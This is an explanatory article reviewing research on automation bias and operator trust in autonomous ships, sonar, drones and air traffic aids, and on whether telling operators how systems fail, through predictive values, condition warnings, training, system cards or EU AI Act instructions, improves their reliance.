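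The Navy's Fighting Instructions of February 2026 introduce "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which will define what a crewed or uncrewed unit can do without waiting for orders. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said a unit's level would depend partly on how well it can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act on it.

A level of this kind is an official statement of how far commanders should trust a vessel. Its usefulness will depend on how specific it is about operating conditions. A boat that avoids other traffic well in open water may avoid it poorly in a crowded strait or when an enemy jams its signals. If the Navy gave the boat one level for all conditions, operators would have to work out for themselves when that level was too high.

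Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, see a danger in the levels between full human control and full autonomy. They adapt the six-level scale for car automation to warships. At level 3, the automation is in control while an operator monitors it, and at level 4 it needs no monitoring but works only in certain conditions.

Frizell and Weir regard level 4 as workable for cars because a car can warn its driver well before it leaves the roads it can handle. A warship that has just been damaged by a missile may have to hand control back without warning. The operator would then face the problems Bainbridge described in the middle of a complicated emergency, perhaps while also doing another main job. They therefore advise designers of highly autonomous warships to avoid both levels if possible.

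They offer no measurements, but they identify a less obvious risk. If a navy automates two sailors' jobs on a ship and asks one person to watch both machines, it has created a level 3 arrangement, perhaps unintentionally. Navies that want smaller crews have a strong reason to do this.

### Mariners' views and remote supervision

Merchant shipping is moving the same way, and its mariners seem open to AI support but wary of depending on it. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. About half were captains or officers of the watch.

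Respondents saw images of two situations in which ships might collide, one simple and one crowded. They said what they would do, then saw advice from a "maritime assistant" with an explanation. They rated their trust after each situation.

On the trust questionnaire, respondents typically disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral about positive statements about it. Their trust was almost the same in both situations. Age and experience at sea made no statistically significant difference, but each age group had so few people that the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

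Respondents also tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Their answers do not establish that they judged independently, because they had mostly chosen the right action already and the assistant never gave wrong advice. The survey therefore could not test whether they would have followed a bad recommendation or rejected a good one.

Their written comments were more revealing. They liked the idea of a tool that saved time and gave young officers confidence, but worried that these officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned faulty sensors, false GPS signals and the number of alarms already on the bridge. These concerns, from people who know the work, are close to Bainbridge's.

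The favourable ratings warrant some caution. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it, and those who finished may have been keener on technology. The researchers also avoided calling the assistant "AI", partly to prevent negative reactions. Trust ratings predict behaviour poorly even when people have used a system for hours, and these respondents had only seen still images of one.

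An operator supervising a ship from shore has even less information. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. It found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in emergencies and in handovers of control, as Frizell and Weir would expect.

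Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to supervise a ship remotely. A backup operator follows the ship's navigation and decides when to take over, while a passive operator stays on standby until the ship sends an alert. The passive arrangement makes it easier for one person to cover several ships, but it depends entirely on each ship detecting its own failures. The *Royal Majesty*, for example, would not have alerted a passive operator while it drifted off course.

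## Whether telling operators how a system fails improves their reliance

An operator who knows when a system tends to fail can watch it closely at those times and do other work the rest of the time. People who favour disclosure expect this knowledge to calibrate operators' trust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that safe operation depends on users' understanding, so developers must invest in communicating clearly about their systems.

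Sceptics think that telling people how a system fails may make them trust it more without making them any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

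Whether disclosure improves reliance depends largely on what operators learn. Telling them that a sonar misses a third of the mines among boulders helps them decide where to look, but telling them only that it is 95% accurate does not.

### An overall reliability figure

A figure for a system's overall reliability helps operators judge it before they have used it, and may correct the impression left by a few memorable errors. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and co-authors in which people searched 200 pictures of military terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with an aid's help. Half of them were then told how many errors the aid had made, and this half rated it more favourably than the others did. In another experiment, by Walliser and co-authors, people who knew how often drones identified targets correctly used a better strategy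 and performed better.

Even a wrong reliability figure may do little to change how people use an aid once they have experience with it. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports experiments in which people heard that an aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when the true figure was 75%. Those who heard 60% continued to underestimate the aid, while those who heard 90% soon corrected their opinion, but all the groups used the aid in much the same way.

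Experience can correct exaggerated claims about a system's reliability, but only if the system errs often enough for users to notice. Nobody could tell from a few days' use that a claim of one failure in 100,000 uses was false. Operators also can't tell from an overall failure rate whether to doubt the system more when it sounds an alarm or when it stays silent.

### Predictive values and hit rates

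Operators can use predictive values, such as the chance that an alarm is true, to decide how far to rely on a system. Manufacturers can more easily supply hit rates, the share of real events that trigger an alarm. But a hit rate is of little use without the base rate, and an operator may mistake a 95% hit rate for a 95% chance that an alarm is true.

Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of information by testing 60 students in the drone simulator that Schuler and Yang later used. The students had to steady a drifting circle and could open photos to check for threats. One group was told the detector's predictive values, another its overall accuracy, and the third its hit rate and correct rejection rate, the share of harmless cases in which it gave no alarm. Each student used two detectors for 50 trials each. One was right 90% of the time, and the other was right 74% of the time, with a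 PPV of 54% and an NPV of 92%.

| What students heard | Silences accepted without checking, poorer detector | Total score | Silences accepted without checking, better detector | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 10.97 | 91% | 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 10.58 | 80% | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 9.93 | 60% | 11.38 |

Students who were told the system's predictive values relied on its silence much more. They were right to do so, because at least 92% of silences were correct and each check took them away from the tracking task. They and the group told the overall accuracy scored reliably higher than the group told the hit rate. The higher scores came from better tracking, since all three groups detected threats about equally well.

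The information had no reliable effect on compliance. Students told that 54% of the poorer detector's alarms were true followed only 18% of them without checking. Some students said they checked because the tracking task was boring. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups either, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the choice of figure made no difference.

Every group received some information, so the experiment can't show that giving information is better than giving none. It may also understate how useful hit rates are. Du and colleagues did not tell participants that 30% of trials contained a threat, and without this base rate the hit-rate group could not calculate the predictive values. They suggest that giving the base rate, or using counts such as "13 of 24 alarms are true", might have helped.

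### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has two or more levels, such as "caution" for a possible danger and "warning" for a probable one, so the operator gets a rough estimate of its PPV with each alarm. The sonar could sound a warning for objects above its high threshold and a caution for those between the medium and high thresholds. On the open seabed, about 42% of warnings and about 4% of cautions would be true.

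A graded alarm would help most where a single alarm is barely worth answering. In the crowded strait described earlier, a needless stop loses 10 units and ignoring a mine loses 50. Per 10,000 objects, an operator with the ordinary medium-threshold alarm loses 4,950 units by answering every alarm and 4,500 by ignoring them all. An operator with the graded alarm who answers the warnings and ignores the cautions loses about 1,840. Raising the threshold would achieve the same in the strait, but the graded alarm also suits open water, where a needless stop loses 1 unit and the operator should answer both levels.

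The experimental results are less encouraging than the calculations. Du and colleagues conclude from several studies that people generally trust and follow alerts more when the alerts signal a higher likelihood. This shows that people notice the likelihood levels, but not that they make better decisions. In a simulated sonar task by Fletcher and co-authors, rings showing how likely each return was to be a target did not seem to help people tell targets from noise. The middle alert level in Wickens and Colcombe's study gave pilots no general benefit.

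The way a display shows likelihood may affect reliance. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested several displays for an aid that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed the likelihood together with the identification than when it showed the two separately.

### Warnings tied to conditions

Systems often fail more in some conditions than in others, so an operator who knows those conditions can save close monitoring for when it is most useful. Vanessa Bowden and colleagues tested this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023). They argued that operators on the job seldom see a dependable system fail but must still know when it is more likely to fail.

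Bowden and colleagues had participants control simulated air traffic, either by hand or with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed once, leaving one conflict unresolved. The researchers told some participants to expect the same reliability throughout and others to expect it to vary during the session. The failure came when expected reliability was high for some participants and low for others.

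Participants were better at detecting the automation's failure when they expected low reliability at that moment. The automation had not failed before, so this difference must have come from the instructions rather than from experience. Participants also trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and their trust grew as it kept working. The automation reduced their workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better at their other tasks.

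This is the best evidence that disclosure can prepare people for a rare failure, but it does not establish how long the effect would last. Suppose fog raises a system's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 1,000. An operator who hears the fog warning 200 times still has about an 82% chance of never seeing a failure in fog, and might come to treat the warning as a false alarm. The warning also has to be right about when the risk is high, or it may mislead people as the failed highlighting aid did in the 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues.

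Two other experiments gave conflicting results on information of this kind. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed icing. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people that automation would catch slightly under 100% of malfunctions in some circumstances and slightly above 50% in others. According to Du and colleagues, these people did no better than participants in an earlier study who had not been told this. That evidence is weak because it compares separate studies, and the automation failed often enough that people could learn its pattern of failures without being told.

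### Reasons why an aid errs

Operators may also want to know why a system fails. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. An aid indicated whether it had found a soldier.

The students expected the aid to be reliable at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might err, for example because shapes in the terrain can resemble a person. But the explanation also increased their trust and reliance when these were not warranted.

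Both results make sense if people used the explanation to excuse errors instead of predicting them. A student who knows that shadows can fool the aid can use this to excuse any false alarm, but benefits only by recognising pictures with misleading shadows and checking those more carefully. To test whether an explanation helps this way, researchers should score reliance separately for cases with and without the known cause of error. An explanation that improves calibration should lower reliance when the cause is present and leave it high when the cause is absent.

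### A collision aid that explained its advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of explanation with students who steered a simulated ship away from another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students had learned the usual rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes safer.

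In the first experiment, 72 students heard that the aid considered this rule as well as safety and efficiency. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn overall, and 61% of those to turn left. In a 2020 experiment with an aid that ignored the rule, the figure for left turns was 48%. Pharmer and colleagues conclude from this difference that the explanation made students more willing to accept a left turn.

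The comparison is unreliable because the paper's introduction gives the earlier figure as 63%, and if that is the right baseline, there was no improvement. The aid had also changed to take the rule into account, so any improvement could have come from its different advice rather than from the explanation.

The second experiment is a better test because 56 students used the same aid, and only half saw its confidence in each recommendation. The table covers the 32 problems that required a turn and combines both groups.

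| Problems | Recommendations that were right | Confidence displayed | Recommendations students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| 11 moderate | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| 12 hard | about 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

Students followed the aid less on hard problems, contrary to what Pharmer and colleagues had predicted. Showing students the confidence figures did not reliably change how often they followed the aid or how much they said they trusted it. Those who saw the figures followed 75% of recommendations to turn, compared with 72% for those who did not. They also followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out some harm.

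The display may have failed because it greatly understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. Accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points between easy and hard problems, while displayed confidence fell by at most 15. A student who saw "76%" could not have known that the aid was always right on such problems.

The safety scores are harder to explain. When the aid recommended the wrong turn, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of about 57 pixels, compared with about 21 for those who rejected it. Spotting the "wrong" advice therefore did not lead to a safer manoeuvre, so a display that helped students spot it was unlikely to improve their safety.

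Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45 in the first experiment and at 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. These figures are well above Patton's average of 0.15, but trust still accounted for less than half of the variation in compliance. The students rated their trust at the end, in the same questionnaire where they reported whether they had followed the advice, which may have strengthened the correlations.

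Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which transparency increased dependence on automation and improved accuracy. (Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as large in one place and small to medium in another.) Their own negative result is therefore better evidence against the confidence display they tested than against transparency in general.

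### Explanations from a dashboard or a chatbot

An AI system can also explain each of its verdicts. In the drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a dashboard showed which features of the data had led the system to report an attack and how the data would have had to differ to change the verdict. Users could also edit the data and see how the verdict changed. The chatbot used a language model to answer questions based on the same evidence.

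Both forms of explanation made people more accurate overall, but also made them more likely to give up a correct judgement when the system was wrong, especially with the chatbot.

People rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 compared with 3.90) and felt they understood the system slightly better (3.78 compared with 3.68), but their decisions were no better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the advice without inspecting the data. They propose designs that make people stop and think before they accept a verdict.

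The experiment explained individual verdicts to participants but did not tell them when the system was likely to fail, such as which kinds of attack it tended to confuse. A list of the features behind a verdict can be accurate even if the verdict is wrong. The result is good evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but it is not evidence against the condition warnings that Bowden and colleagues tested.

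### Failures met in training

Trainers can let operators experience a failure instead of only describing it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended what to do.

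All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also did not signal two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both misses. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and met misses in training |
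|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Students who had already experienced a failure were far better prepared for the first miss than those who had only been warned. By the second miss, the warned-only group had also experienced a failure, and the difference had almost disappeared. The percentages are rough because only 23 students completed the experiment.

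The benefit did not extend to how students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them check more when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function.

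The experiment supports specific training, but it does not prove that experiencing failures works better than a good description of them. The warned-only group heard that failures might occur, which is much vaguer than hearing that the alarm might stay silent during a gas leak. A third group given a precise description would have been a fairer test of disclosure.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a benefit for diagnoses too. They had 88 engineering students use a newer version of the simulation. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Then, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, every student received a wrong one. Nine (20%) of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of those who had.

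The early failure also affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. This is close to ideal for trainers, since the students came to trust the aid again without giving up their checks. However, the session lasted about two hours at most, so the experiment can't show whether students would keep checking after months of good performance.

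Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Telling these students to check the readings would not have helped, because they had already done so.

Training reduced the share of students who made the error from about one in five to one in 20, which would be a valuable improvement in a control room. Some trained students still made the error, so Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias is defensible if "prevent" means "eliminate."

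### Rewriting "95% accurate"

The sonar gives the right answer for 95% of objects on the open seabed, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Suppose 80% of the objects lie on sand and 20% among boulders, and that one in every hundred objects in each place is a mine. The figures below are invented, but they average out to the sonar's performance in the earlier examples.

| | Sand | Boulders | Whole seabed |
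|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 97% | 87% | 95% |
| Alarms that are true | 24% | 5% | 15% |
| Mines missed | 4 in 100 | 34 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Silences that hide a mine | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 940 |

A more useful statement for the crew might read:

- Where one object in 100 is a mine, about 24 of every 100 alarms over sand are mines, and about 5 of every 100 among boulders.
- The sonar misses about 4 of every 100 mines over sand and 34 of every 100 among boulders.
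- Measure the echo from the test target every morning. If it is more than a fifth weaker than normal, the sonar is missing more mines than these figures suggest.
- Investigate every alarm. Among boulders, or after a weak test echo, study the raw picture even when there is no alarm.

The advice in the last line follows from the losses assumed earlier: 1 unit for a needless stop, 50 for ignoring a mine and 0.1 for a glance at the raw picture. Even among boulders, 5% of alarms are true, which is above the 2% cut-off for answering them. Trusting a silence among boulders loses 0.2 units on average, so a glance is worthwhile if it reliably reveals a mine. Over sand, trusting a silence loses only about 0.02 units, so a glance is not worthwhile. An operator who knew only the average for the whole seabed would calculate a loss of 0.05 units and never look, even among boulders.

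The statement is accurate only if its base rate is, so the first line would be badly wrong on the training range. The action would also change in the crowded strait, where the cut-off for stopping is 17%. There the operator should stop for an alarm over sand, but should stop for one among boulders only if a check confirms it.

A printed statement also can't replace a display that shows what the system is doing now. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) lists what pilots need to know about an aircraft's automatic flight system, including its current targets, whether it is nearing a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. The sonar could display a message when the ship reaches an area with boulders, so that the operator doesn't have to notice the change in the seabed.

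The sign of failure also has to be hard to miss. When the *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, its receiver displayed small letters to show that it was estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, but the officers did not act on them.

No experiment has tested a statement with all four parts. Du and colleagues' results support telling operators what share of alarms are true, and Bowden and colleagues' results support telling them the conditions. In the student experiment on sonar mine detection, a briefing on the aid's errors raised trust without reliably improving detection, but the briefing did not describe where the aid would fail or what to do about it.

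### Failure-mode analysis, system cards and the law

Developers have to find out how a system fails before they can tell operators about it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for doing this during design. Analysts diagram what the person and the machine each do and mark every point where they exchange information. For each point, they ask how the exchange could go wrong and trace the causes and consequences.

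Analysts ask about more than the machine's accuracy. For example, they ask whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the data can greatly change its output, and how well it handles data near the limits of what its designers planned for.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based the case on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. If the AI's recommendation is too hard to understand in the time available, the controller may ignore it or accept it without understanding it. If such problems recur, controllers could start to ignore the AI altogether. Larwood and colleagues also identify possible causes, such as recommendations that keep changing when the data changes slightly.

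The method is meant to help designers, and Larwood and colleagues did not test whether it helps operators. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* similarly suggests that a list of failure types may not improve anyone's understanding of how to prevent failures, but could help testers look for hazards. Someone still has to turn the findings into a short instruction for the person on watch.

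Developers of large AI models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) warned that the model's false statements could become more dangerous as it became more truthful, because users would learn to trust it. Bainbridge's followers have the same worry about dependable machines. But a system card can run to more than 100 pages, covers a model with thousands of uses, and rarely gives the model's accuracy for any one user's work.

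The European Union's AI Act requires more specific information for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to run critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

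The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems, so a navy's sonar would not need such instructions.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act asks for accuracy and the measures used to express it, but does not specify predictive values. A provider could therefore report a hit rate and a correct rejection rate, the combination that helped Du and colleagues' students least. Article 14's requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail, but most of those who received only this warning still overlooked the first miss.

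No published experiment seems to have tested whether operators rely on a system more appropriately after reading a failure-mode analysis, a system card or instructions written for Article 13. The closest work is on model cards, which are similar but shorter documents. Crisan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people about an interactive model card. Some were analysts who used AI models at work without being experts in them. Such interviews can show what confuses readers, but not whether they would catch a failure afterwards.

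The Act requires instructions that the organisations using a system can understand, but it does not require providers to test them with operators. EU law is stricter about the leaflets in medicine packets, which must reflect consultations with the patients who will read them.
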